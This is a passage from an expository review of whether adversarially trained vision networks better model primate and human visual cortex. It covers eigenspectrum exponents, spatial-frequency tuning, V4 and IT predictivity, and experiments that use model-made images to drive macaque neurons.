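One proposed explanation concerns how a population of neurons divides its activity between coarse and fine features. Principal component analysis finds the pattern of activity across neurons that varies most from image to image, then the pattern that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. The list of variances is the eigenspectrum. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, measured it in about 10,000 neurons in the V1 of awake mice. The variance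 of the nth component followed a power law,

$$\lambda_n \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

with α about 1.04. The tenth component therefore had roughly a tenth of the variance of the first, and the hundredth roughly a hundredth.

Stringer and colleagues proved that if the variance falls more slowly than this, the responses cannot be a smooth function of the image, so tiny changes to the image can dominate the population's activity. A simplified calculation shows why. Later components carry finer detail, so treat the nth component's response as a wave over the space of possible images. If the images vary along d independent dimensions, the number of different waves with up to k cycles grows as kᵈ, so the nth wave has about n^(1/d) cycles. A small step in the image changes a wave in proportion to its height and its number of cycles. The total squared change in the response is then proportional to

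$$S=\sum_{n=1}^{N} n^{-\alpha}\, n^{2/d}$$

As the number of components N grows, this sum stays finite only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d. Photographs vary along so many dimensions that 2/d is close to zero, so the threshold is just above 1. The threshold is higher for simpler sets of images, which vary along fewer dimensions, and Stringer and colleagues found larger exponents when they showed mice such images.

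The table gives S for very large d, with the first component contributing 1.

| Exponent α | 100 components | 10,000 components | 1,000,000 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.6 | 199 | 1,999 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

At an exponent of 0.5, nearly all the sensitivity comes from the fine components, and the sensitivity keeps growing as the population gets larger. At an exponent of 1.5, the first hundred components account for over 90% of it.

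Kong and colleagues found an exponent of at least 1 in macaque V1 too, although 166 neurons are too few for a precise estimate. They also measured the exponents of standard and robust ResNets on about 2,800 photographs. The robust networks had higher exponents than their standard counterparts across the layers, as the theory would suggest, but still far below 1. Across all 40 networks, the correlation between the exponent and accuracy under attack was only 0.362. It fell to 0.159, which is not significant, when they used ridge regression to choose the layer most like V1.

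The weak correlation casts more doubt on using the theorem to explain robustness than on the theorem itself. The theorem applies as the number of components grows without limit, but a network layer has a fixed number. It also shows that a smooth response requires a fast decline in the eigenspectrum, but not that a fast decline is enough. For example, a layer with a single unit that switches abruptly from off to on has only one component, yet a tiny change to the input near the switching point can flip it. Finally, the eigenspectrum comes from responses to photographs. If the off-manifold account is right, adversarial changes are mostly in directions in which photographs don't vary, so the measurement hardly covers them.

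Newer work has also revised the biological target. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2025) reanalysed mouse V1 data with methods that handle noise better and found a "broken" power law. According to *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, the exponent they found is about 0.5 for the first ten components and about 1.2 for the rest. This undermines the idea that the cortex sits at the edge of smoothness, but it is still consistent with a smooth cortical code, because smoothness depends on the later components, whose variance declines faster than Stringer and colleagues thought. If macaques are similar, the robust networks are further from the brain than they seemed in 2022.

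There is some evidence that the spectrum itself affects robustness. In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar and colleagues (2020) trained a small network with 2,000 hidden units, using a penalty that pushed its spectrum towards 1/n. The network became considerably more robust to one-step attacks and PGD without training on adversarial images. It was still far less robust than adversarially trained networks, and the task was recognising handwritten digits, so the effect may be small in a large network trained on photographs.

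For V1 predictivity, there is a better explanation than the exponent. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, split the error of an encoding model into contributions from the layer's separate patterns of activity across images, or modes:

$$E=\sum_i W_i E_i$$

Here Wᵢ is the share of the neurons' response variance that lies along mode i, and Eᵢ is the factor that multiplies this share to give its contribution to the readout's error. Eᵢ depends on the eigenspectrum and the number of training images, and it is small for high-variance modes because the readout learns those first. Suppose a layer has two modes, and Eᵢ is 0.1 for the high-variance mode and 0.6 for the low-variance one. If the neurons' variance is split equally between the modes, the total error is 0.35. If 80% of it lies along the high-variance mode, the error is 0.2,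 even though the layer's spectrum is the same.

Canatar and colleagues found that adversarial training improves V1 prediction by bringing a network's main patterns of activity closer to those in V1. The features that account for most of the variance in a robust network's activity are more similar to the features that V1 neurons respond to, so the improvement is not only due to the network having fewer effective dimensions.

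### Spatial frequency

The obvious candidate for those features is coarser detail. Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in a pattern per degree of visual angle, and fine stripes have a high frequency. Kong and colleagues showed each network 1,000 small striped patches with ten orientations, ten frequencies and ten positions of the stripes, and noted which frequency each unit preferred. They compared the distribution of preferences with published measurements from 101 cells in macaque V1. The score was

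$$\text{score}=1-\max_f\,|F_{\text{network}}(f)-F_{\text{V1}}(f)|$$

where F(f) is the share of units or cells that prefer a frequency no higher than f. About 87% of the V1 cells preferred frequencies below 5.6 cycles per degree. If only 65% of a layer's units did, and the gap was no larger at any other frequency, the score would be 0.78.

The standard ResNet-50 scored 0.763 and the robust one 0.817. For the ResNet-18s, which had a smaller training budget, the scores were 0.771 and 0.790. These differences are modest, and the scores varied by about 0.03 to 0.04 between simulated experiments, each with 150 randomly chosen units. Even the robust networks had many units that responded most strongly to the finest stripes in the test, whereas few V1 cells did.

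Across the 40 networks, the spatial-frequency score correlated at 0.544 with accuracy under attack and at 0.663 with V1 predictivity. One can use these figures to estimate how much of the link between robustness and V1 predictivity remains after allowing for spatial frequency. The partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.772-0.544\times0.663}{\sqrt{(1-0.544^2)(1-0.663^2)}}\approx 0.65$$

So preferred frequency seems to explain some, but not most, of the link. This estimate of its role is probably too low, because the score is a crude summary of frequency tuning, and controlling for an imprecise measure of a confound removes only part of the confound's effect.

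Other findings also suggest that robust networks may predict V1 responses better because they rely less on fine detail. Kong and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training and training on noisy images both made networks less sensitive to high-frequency noise and more sensitive to noise at low and middle frequencies. They also cite a face-recognition network that developed coarser filters after training on blurred images. In addition, a hand-built front end that imitates V1 makes networks more robust to small image changes. If discouraging fine detail is enough to improve V1 predictions, adversarial training is just one way to do it. Comparing robust networks with standard ones that have the same frequency preferences would test this. The improvement levels off at a training budget of 0.5, which fits this explanation fairly well, since a network might need only mild adversarial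 training to stop relying on the finest detail.

### V4 and images unlike photographs

Neurons in V4, further along the ventral stream, respond to curves, textures and parts of shapes, so frequency preferences alone are less likely to explain a good fit. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, tested 38 networks on recordings of V4 responses to naturalistic and synthetic images in three macaques. The naturalistic images showed computer-rendered objects, such as chairs or faces, on unrelated photographic backgrounds. The synthetic images contained abstract curves and textures that an earlier study had generated with AlexNet to drive the recorded neurons. Ren and Bashivan fitted each readout on naturalistic images only, then used it to predict responses to both kinds.

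All the networks did much worse on the synthetic images, scoring from 0.35 to 0.61, compared with 0.68 to 0.84 on naturalistic ones. A standard ResNet-50's predictions correlated above 0.6 with responses at 85% of the recording sites for naturalistic images, but at only 38% for synthetic images. The naturalistic test was also not very demanding, since for many sites the first layer of the ResNet-50 predicted responses almost as well as its best layer. On the synthetic images, later layers often did much better than the first.

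Ren and Bashivan then looked for a property of networks that would predict how well they fit V4. On naturalistic images, adversarial robustness was the only measure that correlated significantly with V4 predictivity, mostly because of accuracy under small adversarial perturbations. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs did not predict the fit, and neither did accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions, unusually difficult photographs or corrupted photographs. On synthetic images, the correlation with robustness was not significant.

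But the five networks that best predicted responses to *synthetic* images had all undergone adversarial training. Only 12 of the 38 networks had, so a random ranking would produce this result about 1 time in 630. That figure overstates the evidence, because the 12 were all versions of ResNet-50 and hardly independent. Still, most of them also predicted the responses better than the standard ResNet-50 did, so the architecture can't explain the whole difference.

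These two findings are compatible because predictivity rose and then fell as the ℓ2 training budget increased from 0.01 to 5, and a correlation can easily miss such a pattern. One would expect this pattern if a little robust training removes features that V4 lacks, while a lot of it also suppresses features that V4 has. A network near the top of a robustness leaderboard may therefore be a poor choice for modelling V4.

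Like adversarial training, Momentum Contrast, which trains a network without labels to match different versions of the same photograph, substantially improved predictions for synthetic images in ResNets of three sizes. Training on much larger datasets did not help. Robustness is therefore useful in a V4 model, but the results don't show that it is necessary.

Berrios and Deza (2022), in *Joint Rotational Invariance and Adversarial Training of a Dual-Stream Transformer*, give a cleaner comparison, though with a single network per condition. They started from one pretrained transformer that processes each image in patches of two sizes, and then trained copies of it on adversarial images, rotated images or both. Brain-Score, a public platform that compares networks with primate recordings and behaviour, produced these scores:

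| Further training | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT | Behaviour | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.473 | 0.274 | 0.478 | 0.484 | 0.500 | 83.1% |
| Adversarial | 0.497 | 0.343 | 0.508 | 0.519 | 0.441 | 64.6% |
| Rotation | 0.458 | 0.288 | 0.495 | 0.503 | 0.547 | 79.2% |
| Both | 0.493 | 0.342 | 0.514 | 0.531 | 0.562 | 73.5% |

The score of 0.514 for V4 was the highest of any model on the platform at the time. Adversarial training alone raised it by 0.030, rotation alone by 0.017, and the two together by 0.036. Because the combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, some of the benefit may come from any training that forces the network to tolerate more kinds of change. Berrios and Deza don't report how much the scores vary across repeated training runs, so differences of about 0.01 may be due to chance.

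Adversarial training alone improved the match to all four brain areas but reduced the match to behaviour, from 0.500 to 0.441. So a network can fit neurons better without making more human-like or monkey-like choices. The large fall in ImageNet accuracy may partly explain the worse match to behaviour, since a network that recognises fewer objects will make different choices.

### Similar scores in IT

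In IT, adversarial training makes less difference to neural predictivity. Canatar and colleagues compared 32 networks using recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and robust networks had a clear advantage only in V1. Their V4 result is less favourable to robust networks than Ren and Bashivan's, which may reflect the different images and readouts. Some results do suggest an advantage in IT. The adversarially trained transformer scored 0.035 higher there. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested several models and chose a robust ResNet-50 with a training budget of 2 as their starting model for IT.

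Part of the difficulty is that many networks now predict high-level areas about equally well. Canatar and colleagues point out that this happens even when other tests, such as model metamers, reveal large differences between the networks. A tie on this measure doesn't show that two networks have the same features. Suppose two encoding models both correlate at r with a neuron's responses. The lowest possible correlation between their predictions is

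$$r^2-(1-r^2)=2r^2-1$$

Two models whose predictions each correlate with brain responses at r = 0.8 could correlate with each other at only 0.28. If both scored 0.6, roughly the best score on Ren and Bashivan's synthetic images, they could correlate with each other at −0.28.

Ren and Bashivan compared models whose scores for the same V4 site were within 2% of each other, and found that their predictions for individual images often differed widely. Averaging the predictions of several networks improved the score on naturalistic images by 3.3% over the best single network, so the networks must have been making partly different errors. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports that standard and robust encoding models predicted brain responses about equally well, but imperceptible changes to an image altered the standard models' predictions far more. Models that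 predict responses to existing images equally well can therefore differ in how well they can be used to control neurons with new images.

### Comparing how brains and networks separate categories

An encoding model can score well if a layer contains the right features, even if the network barely uses them to recognise objects. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2026) uses a method that focuses on the features that separate categories.

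To separate pictures of faces from pictures of cars, for example, a linear classifier finds the weighted sum of a monkey's neural responses that best distinguishes them. The value of that sum for an image is its decision variable. A typical car falls far on the car side, while a car with round headlights and a grille like a mouth might fall close to the boundary. Qian and colleagues do the same with the activity in a network's last layer before the class scores, after reducing each representation to the same number of dimensions. They then correlate the monkey's decision variables with the network's across the images of one category at a time. Getting the category right therefore doesn't raise the correlation, which is high only if the same cars are unusually face-like for both the monkey and the network.

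Noise in the recordings would make the correlation too low, so the monkey's neurons and the network's units are each split into random halves to correct for it. The corrected value is the geometric mean of the correlations between monkey halves and network halves, divided by the geometric mean of the correlation between the two monkey halves and the correlation between the two network halves. For instance, if the correlations are 0.2 between monkey and network halves, 0.6 within the monkey and 0.8 within the network, the corrected value is 0.2/√(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.29.

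The recordings came from two macaques, with 100 V4 and IT neurons in each, and covered 3,200 images in eight categories.

| Comparison | Decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks with monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 robust networks with monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with monkeys | 0.24 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

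Robust networks were no more similar to the monkeys than standard networks were, and the difference between 0.29 and 0.27 is too small to show that they were less similar. However, robust networks with different architectures were very similar to one another and much less similar to standard networks. Adversarial training apparently leads networks towards a shared way of separating categories that differs from the monkeys'.

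This is compatible with the V1 and V4 results, because a network could easily pass the test used in those studies and fail the one Qian and colleagues used. Kong and colleagues and Ren and Bashivan fitted their readouts to the neurons, which tests whether a network contains the right features. Qian and colleagues fitted theirs to the categories, which tests whether the same features distinguish one car from another when the task is to tell cars from faces.

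This result calls for some caution because the sample was small, with two monkeys and 200 neurons. The monkeys only looked at the images, so the decision variables come from the neural recordings, not from choices the monkeys made. Qian and colleagues compared V4 neurons with the networks' second-to-last layer, although earlier layers usually match V4 better. The standard and robust groups also contained different architectures. Among the standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be less similar to the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70), so the mix of networks in each group matters. Given this trend, the robust networks' lower accuracy on clean images should have slightly increased their similarity to the monkeys.

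The training budget may matter more. The nine robust networks came from RobustBench, a leaderboard whose contributors usually train for roughly its ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. In ℓ2 terms, that budget allows changes up to about twelve times as large as the level at which the V1 benefit stops growing. Ren and Bashivan's V4 scores were falling at large training budgets. Training otherwise identical networks with ℓ2 budgets from 0.1 to 5 would show whether mild adversarial training increases decision variable correlation. Until someone runs that test, the finding applies mainly to networks built to be as robust as possible.

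### Human brain data

Human fMRI studies also find that the benefit of robustness depends on the images. *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* (Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 ImageNet networks with fMRI responses to natural and synthetic images. It measured "effective robustness", which is a network's accuracy on unusual images beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict. This measure does not involve adversarial attacks. For example, if networks with 76% accuracy on normal photographs typically get 40% on images with altered textures, one that gets 48% has an effective robustness of 8 percentage points.

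Effective robustness to altered textures correlated with similarity to V1 and V2 whether people had seen natural photographs or synthetic images. In V4 and IT, the correlation appeared only for fMRI responses to synthetic images. Natural photographs may be too easy a test to separate good models of these areas from mediocre ones, as seemed to be the case in the macaque V4 data. But these are again correlations across networks that differ in many other ways, so they can't show that training a network for robustness would make it more brain-like.

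*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) compares CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, with two adversarially trained variants. An encoding model predicts brain responses from a network's activity, but this study did the reverse, predicting each network's activity from people's fMRI responses to photographs. The predictions for the robust variants were more accurate and were also better for identifying which photograph a person had been looking at.

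Adversarial training could raise correlations simply by removing faint, unpredictable variation from a network's activity, which would make the remaining activity easier to predict from anything, including a brain scan. The identification result makes this less likely, because a representation that had only lost detail would make photographs harder to tell apart. In a study that Reznik and colleagues cite, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) report that adversarial robustness also substantially improves predictions across the whole human auditory cortex. Spatial frequency cannot explain that gain, although sounds also have fine detail that adversarial training might suppress.

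## Driving neurons with images made by a model

In a neural control experiment, a researcher uses an encoding model to make an image that should raise or lower a neuron's response by a chosen amount, then shows the image to the animal. This is a harder test than predicting responses to photographs. Robust networks do much better on it than standard networks with similar neural predictivity. However, nearly all the direct comparisons come from one research group, and the most detailed results cover only ten recording sites.

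### Why control is harder than prediction

In an encoding model's formula, w·φ(x) + b, the weights w define a direction in the space of possible layer activity. This direction is the encoding axis, and images further along it have higher predicted responses. The gradient gives the pixel changes that move an image along this axis fastest:

$$\nabla_x \hat r(x)=J(x)^{\top}w$$

Here r̂ is the predicted response, and the matrix J(x) lists how fast each unit in the layer changes with each pixel value. The search works like PGD in adversarial training, except that it increases the predicted response instead of the loss. Suppose the model predicts 80 spikes per second for a photograph of a dog and the target is 150. The search changes the image by a small step along the gradient, recalculates the gradient for the new image, and repeats until the prediction reaches 150 or the total change reaches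 the perturbation budget.

The neuron will follow only if its own gradient points in a similar direction. For a small change of size ε along the model's gradient, the neuron's response r changes by about

$$\Delta r\approx \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x r\|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With 150,528 pixel values, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically around 1/388. Random noise therefore has only about a quarter of one per cent of the largest possible effect on a neuron, and a model whose gradient is unrelated to the neuron's would do no better.

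Good neural predictivity on photographs doesn't guarantee a small θ. The search also makes the model's errors matter more, because it picks the changes with the largest predicted effects and so favours those the model overestimates. A model with a few large overestimates could predict responses to photographs well and still be useless for controlling neurons.

### Early results with standard networks

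Images made with standard networks can drive neurons if they don't have to stay close to a photograph. In a 2019 experiment that MIT News covered, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used an encoding model based on AlexNet to make abstract images to activate chosen neurons in macaque V4. These images activated the neurons more strongly than hundreds of naturalistic images did. Other images activated one neuron while keeping the rest of the recorded group fairly quiet.

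Standard networks did less well when the image had to stay close to a photograph. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) altered photographs of human faces so that face-selective neurons in macaque IT would respond as they do to monkey faces. The changes were still large for adversarial examples, with ℓ2 sizes of about 21 to 43. The encoding model, a standard ResNet-101 with a linear readout fitted to 22 neurons, explained about 40% of the variance in those neurons' responses to new images.

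Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell neural responses to human faces from responses to monkey faces, and counted a changed image as a success if the classifier labeled the response to it as a response to a monkey face. At the largest image change, the best method based on the encoding model succeeded for 19% of the images. A generative network trained to turn human faces into monkey faces, without any information about neurons, succeeded for 21%, and blending each photograph with the closest monkey face succeeded for 10%. The encoding model therefore had no advantage over the generative network. Adversarial images designed for 14 standard networks had essentially no effect on the neurons.

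### How sensitive single sites in IT are

Guo and colleagues used a robust network and much smaller changes. They recorded from 21 sites in the IT cortex of a macaque, where each site is an electrode that picks up a small cluster of neurons. Their aim was to compare each site's worst-case sensitivity with that of single units in a network. Sites and units have different scales, so they divided by the standard deviation σᵢ of each one's responses to unaltered photographs:

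$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\;\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\,|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)|\Big]$$

If a site's responses to photographs have a standard deviation of 40 spikes per second and the worst-case alterations change its response by 20 on average, its normalised sensitivity is 0.5.

Nobody can compute the maximum for a real neuron, so Guo and colleagues worked toward it over six days of recording. They started with a robust ResNet-50 and a readout with random weights, so the first altered images could not target any real site. For each photograph and site, they used PGD to search for one alteration that would raise the predicted response and one that would lower it, then kept the one with the larger predicted effect. The monkey saw the original and altered images in random order for 100 milliseconds each. The two versions of a photograph appeared about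 25 minutes apart on average, so adaptation to the first version could not explain a difference in the neurons' responses.

After each session, Guo and colleagues retrained the whole network on the recorded responses, including responses to altered images, and used it to make new images for the next day. If the model had wrongly predicted that a faint stripe would excite a site, retraining on the recordings corrected that mistake. Between the second and sixth days, the measured effect of alterations with ε = 1 grew 2.7-fold.

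Noise in the recordings could have inflated these figures. If noise raises a site's response by 10 spikes half the time and lowers it by 10 the other half, the average absolute change is 10 even though the alteration did nothing. Guo and colleagues avoided this by counting a change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's model had predicted and as negative otherwise, which would make the average in this example zero.

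In a standard ResNet-50, units in the last layer before the class scores were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites. Units in two robust networks trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The attacks on the networks had full access to their weights and used 100 random starts, while the attacks on IT relied on an approximate model, so the true sensitivity of the IT sites is at least as high as measured. Better attacks on IT could only widen its gap with the robust networks and narrow its gap with the standard one.

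By this measure, a training budget of 3 already makes a network's units too stable to match IT. The starting model, trained with a budget of 2, did better than the other candidates on two similarity measures that used photographs. Alterations aimed at one of its layers also affected IT the most, even without a fitted readout. These results fit the prediction that an intermediate training budget gives the best match to the brain.

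The smallest changes, of ε = 1, were nearly invisible. When people saw two images in quick succession and judged whether they were identical, they detected these changes with 51% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A change of this size is smaller than turning one black pixel white.

Larger alterations overrode the sites' usual preferences. For 17 sites, Guo and colleagues found the ImageNet categories that produced the strongest and weakest responses, then altered images from the weakest categories to raise the response. An average change of about 4 was enough to match the response to the preferred category. At ε = 10, the altered images drove the sites to about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred categories.

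One of these sites preferred pressure gauges and responded weakly to dogs, yet a slightly altered image of a dog could drive it more strongly than an image of a gauge. The altered dog did not look like a gauge, and altered images usually didn't resemble the site's preferred category. A site that prefers gauges among unaltered photographs is therefore not a gauge detector. Even changes designed with a robust network can drive a neuron without making the image look more like another object.

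### From single sites to the whole visual system

Guo and colleagues called their result an apparent paradox, because perception seems stable while the neurons that support it are sensitive. They suggested that object recognition might be less robust than people assume, or that the brain might correct errors by combining many neurons. The first suggestion is plausible, because researchers have since used robust networks to make fairly small image changes that alter what people report seeing.

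Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that the apparent paradox arises only if a few IT neurons encode each object category, so that changing one neuron's response changes what the animal recognises. They argued that the experiment is evidence against this assumption if the altered images did not fool the monkey, but nobody tested whether they did. In their view, single neurons being robust is neither necessary nor sufficient for the whole system to be robust.

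A decision's sensitivity to small image changes depends on the directions of its neurons' gradients as well as their lengths. Suppose a decision depends on the average of 100 neurons, each with a gradient of length g. If the gradients all point the same way, the average also has a gradient of length g, and the decision is as easy to attack as a single neuron. If they are all at right angles, the gradient of the average has length g/√100, or g/10, and the decision is a tenth as sensitive. Single-site measurements can't distinguish these cases. The same calculation applies to networks, so comparing IT sites with robust units is still informative about individual units, but it doesn't show which system makes more stable decisions.

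One reader on an online forum took the result as a hopeful sign that machines could learn robust concepts of value. The reader reasoned that a monkey's visual concepts seem about as robust as those of an adversarially trained network, and that the human cortex has a fairly uniform structure, so a machine might develop concepts such as "good" or "ethical" that are at least as robust as a person's. This argument depends on generalizing from single sites to whole concepts, which Lonnqvist and colleagues reject. It also depends on generalizing from pictures of dogs to moral concepts, for which the experiment offers no evidence.

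### Equal predictions but unequal control

Guo and colleagues did not run the six-day procedure with a standard network, so their experiment can't show how much the robust one helped. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two types of network directly. They recorded from face patches, regions of IT with many face-selective neurons, in two macaques. For each recording site, they fitted one encoding model to a standard ResNet-50 and another to a robust ResNet-50, using responses to 800 photographs. At many sites, the two models predicted responses to other photographs almost equally well.

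The researchers then focused on the five most reliable sites. For each site and model, they took ten photographs and made 11 versions of each, whose predicted responses rose in even steps from below the site's response to the original to above it. They made the versions with feature accentuation, which strengthens or weakens the features in a photograph that the model relies on. The monkey saw the images the next day. If the model had the right features, the site's response should have risen steadily across the 11 versions. They repeated the experiment on five sites in the second monkey.

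| Correlation between intended and measured response | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Second monkey | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The robust network scored about 0.4 higher in both animals. Scores varied moderately between sites, with standard deviations from 0.06 to 0.19, so the difference is large even for such a small sample. A correlation of 0.86 corresponds to about 73% of the variance explained, and one of 0.47 to about 22%.

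The two networks' images also looked different. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, an abstract by Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) on the same comparison, describes stronger object contours, such as face-like curves, in the robust network's images. The standard network's images mainly had altered textures, such as patterns resembling fur. These differences were judged by eye, but they suggest why the neurons responded differently, since face-selective neurons may well respond more to the shape of a face than to hair.

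A possible objection is that the robust network's images changed more, and a larger change might affect neurons more whatever its content. The experiment matched the two models' predicted responses but not the size of the image changes, and a robust network usually needs a larger change to reach the same prediction.

A second experiment largely answers this. Prince and colleagues made controversial stimuli, here images for which one model predicted a strong response and the other a weak one. Both models made predictions about the same images, so the size of the change could not favour either. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses. Wang (2025) adds in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* that the neurons' responses fell for images made to raise the standard model's prediction and lower the robust model's, and rose for images made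 to do the opposite.

This suggests that the two networks share the features that predict responses to photographs, and that many of the standard network's other features are irrelevant to the neurons. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (Skrill, 2025) applies a similar method to hearing, using synthetic sounds for which standard and robust networks predict different responses across the auditory cortex.

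A larger study from the same group makes it less likely that the result is specific to ResNet-50 or to face patches. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports recordings in five macaques from V3 (an area between V2 and V4), V4 and the front part of IT. The encoding models used ten networks, including AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers. All except AlexNet predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. Images made with the adversarially trained ResNet and transformer most consistently changed the neurons' responses in the intended way, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites.

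These correlations do not measure the size of the effect. If a model predicts a rise of 50 spikes per second and the neuron's response rises steadily by only 5, the correlation can still be close to 1. High scores therefore show that a model found image changes that affect the neuron's response, but not that it can set the response to a chosen value.

### Why prediction and control come apart

In the larger study, models that failed at control tended to make very fine patterns that had little effect on neurons. Yet some of these models could still predict which images made by other models would work. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain both odd findings with a simple linear model.

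Suppose a neuron's response is a weighted sum of uncorrelated features with true weights wᵢ, and a regression estimates these weights as ŵᵢ. If feature i has variance λᵢ across photographs, the prediction error is

$$E_{\text{pred}}=\sum_i \lambda_i\,(\hat w_i-w_i)^2$$

A mistake about a feature that hardly varies between photographs adds almost nothing to this error. To control the neuron, however, an experimenter changes the features in proportion to ŵ, whether or not photographs vary in that way. The neuron's actual change, as a share of the predicted change, is

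$$\frac{w\cdot\hat w}{\|\hat w\|^2}$$

and this formula doesn't contain λᵢ at all. Consider a neuron that responds only to a coarse feature with variance 1 and ignores a fine feature with variance 0.01. Its true weights are (1, 0).

| Fitted weights (coarse, fine) | Correlation with the neuron's responses to photographs | Share of the predicted change that occurs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.3) | above 0.99 | 92% |
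| (1, 3) | 0.96 | 10% |

Both models predict responses to photographs very well, and with real, noisy recordings it would be hard to tell them apart. But the second model puts most of each image change into the fine feature, which the neuron ignores, so it controls the neuron poorly. It can still predict the effects of the first model's images well, and much more accurately than the effects of its own, because the first model mostly changes the coarse feature.

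Regression tends to make this kind of mistake. In ordinary least squares with n photographs and noise of variance σ², the typical squared error in the weight of a feature with variance λᵢ is σ²/(nλᵢ). A feature with a hundredth of the variance therefore gets a weight with errors ten times as large. Multiplying the squared error by λᵢ gives the feature's contribution to the prediction error, which is σ²/n for every feature, so prediction scores don't show which weights are badly estimated. Ridge regression reduces the problem, but a strong penalty also suppresses fine features that the neuron uses. Wang and colleagues use random matrix theory to predict which weights will be least reliable, given the number of images, the number of features and the noise in the neurons.

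This explanation applies the off-manifold account to the readout instead of the classifier. Adversarial training plausibly helps because it reduces the layer's response to faint patterns that photographs rarely contain. A readout would then need very large weights for its predictions to depend on those patterns, and ridge regression penalizes large weights. The theory doesn't prove this, because it takes the features as given and doesn't model how a network learns them.

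If the theory is right, confining the search to natural-looking images should also help, even with a standard network. There is some evidence that this works in people. Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* includes a test of BrainDiVE, which uses an encoding model of fMRI responses to guide a diffusion model. When twelve new participants saw the resulting images in a scanner, the images activated the intended brain regions and produced more category-selective responses than natural images did. The robust network's advantage in monkeys may therefore be smaller when another model keeps the images realistic.

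### Steering several sites at once

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to produce chosen patterns of response across small groups of IT sites, usually about ten. This is harder than raising one neuron's response without regard to the others. For example, the target might be to raise the responses of three sites equally and leave the other seven unchanged. In six experiments on three macaques, they used the same kind of robust ResNet-50 as Guo and colleagues. On the first day, they recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs and fitted the readout. On the second day, they recorded responses to new photographs and their altered versions.

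Let Δ be the vector of predicted changes across n sites, u the target direction with length 1, and Δ⊥ the part of Δ at right angles to u. The computer searched for the image change that minimised

$$\Big(1-\frac{\Delta\cdot u}{t}\Big)^2+\lambda\,\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{\|\Delta_\perp\|}{\sqrt{n-1}}-b\Big)$$

where t and λ are large constants. The first term becomes smaller as the group moves further in the target direction. The second penalises side effects above a small allowance b. Gaziv and colleagues measured all changes in standard deviations of the responses to ordinary photographs, after removing correlations between sites.

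In one experiment with seven sites, researchers altered photographs to raise one site's response while leaving the other six unchanged. One site normally responded to the photographs with 54 to 294 spikes per second, and the altered versions drove it to 514 on average. A second site, with a normal range of 78 to 223, averaged 252. A third reached 152, within its normal range of 27 to 164. The other sites' responses usually changed little.

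Across four experiments with more general targets, the average movement in the intended direction was 2.7 standard deviations, while ordinary photographs cover a range of about 4. The researchers report an average ratio of intended effect to side effect of 2.6 to 1, but they divide the side effect by √(n − 1) to make groups of different sizes comparable. With ten sites, that divisor is 3, so the total side effect was about 3 standard deviations, slightly more than the intended movement. Side effects went in different directions for different photographs, so averaging over photographs partly cancelled them out and raised the ratio to 4.9 to 1.

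The model mostly predicted correctly which target directions would be easiest to reach, but it overestimated how far the sites would move and underestimated the side effects. To test whether the readout was to blame, Gaziv and colleagues replaced the monkey's sites with units from their own network, so that a perfect readout existed. Even when they fitted the readout on as many photographs as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended effect to side effect was five times lower than predicted. This fits the regression theory well. Estimating the weights can cause a large part of the problem, even when the network has exactly the right features.

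They also tested conditions closer to natural viewing, in which the eyes jump from one part of a scene to another. The monkeys saw sequences of eight crops from each of 12 smartphone photographs, each shown for about 180 milliseconds. The targets were 11 patterns across six sites which, placed side by side, formed the MIT logo, and the measured changes reproduced it recognisably. The computer had to design a separate alteration for every crop, because the model predicted that no single pattern added to all images would work.

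The researchers thought most of the altered images looked nearly the same as the originals, but they did not test this on other observers. Ten sites are a tiny sample of IT, which has about 10 million neurons, so the side effects on the rest are unknown. Gaziv and colleagues showed that a robust network can steer small groups of neurons, but they did not try a standard network. Work by Prince and colleagues suggests that a standard network would do worse.

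### Adversarial probes of models of the human brain

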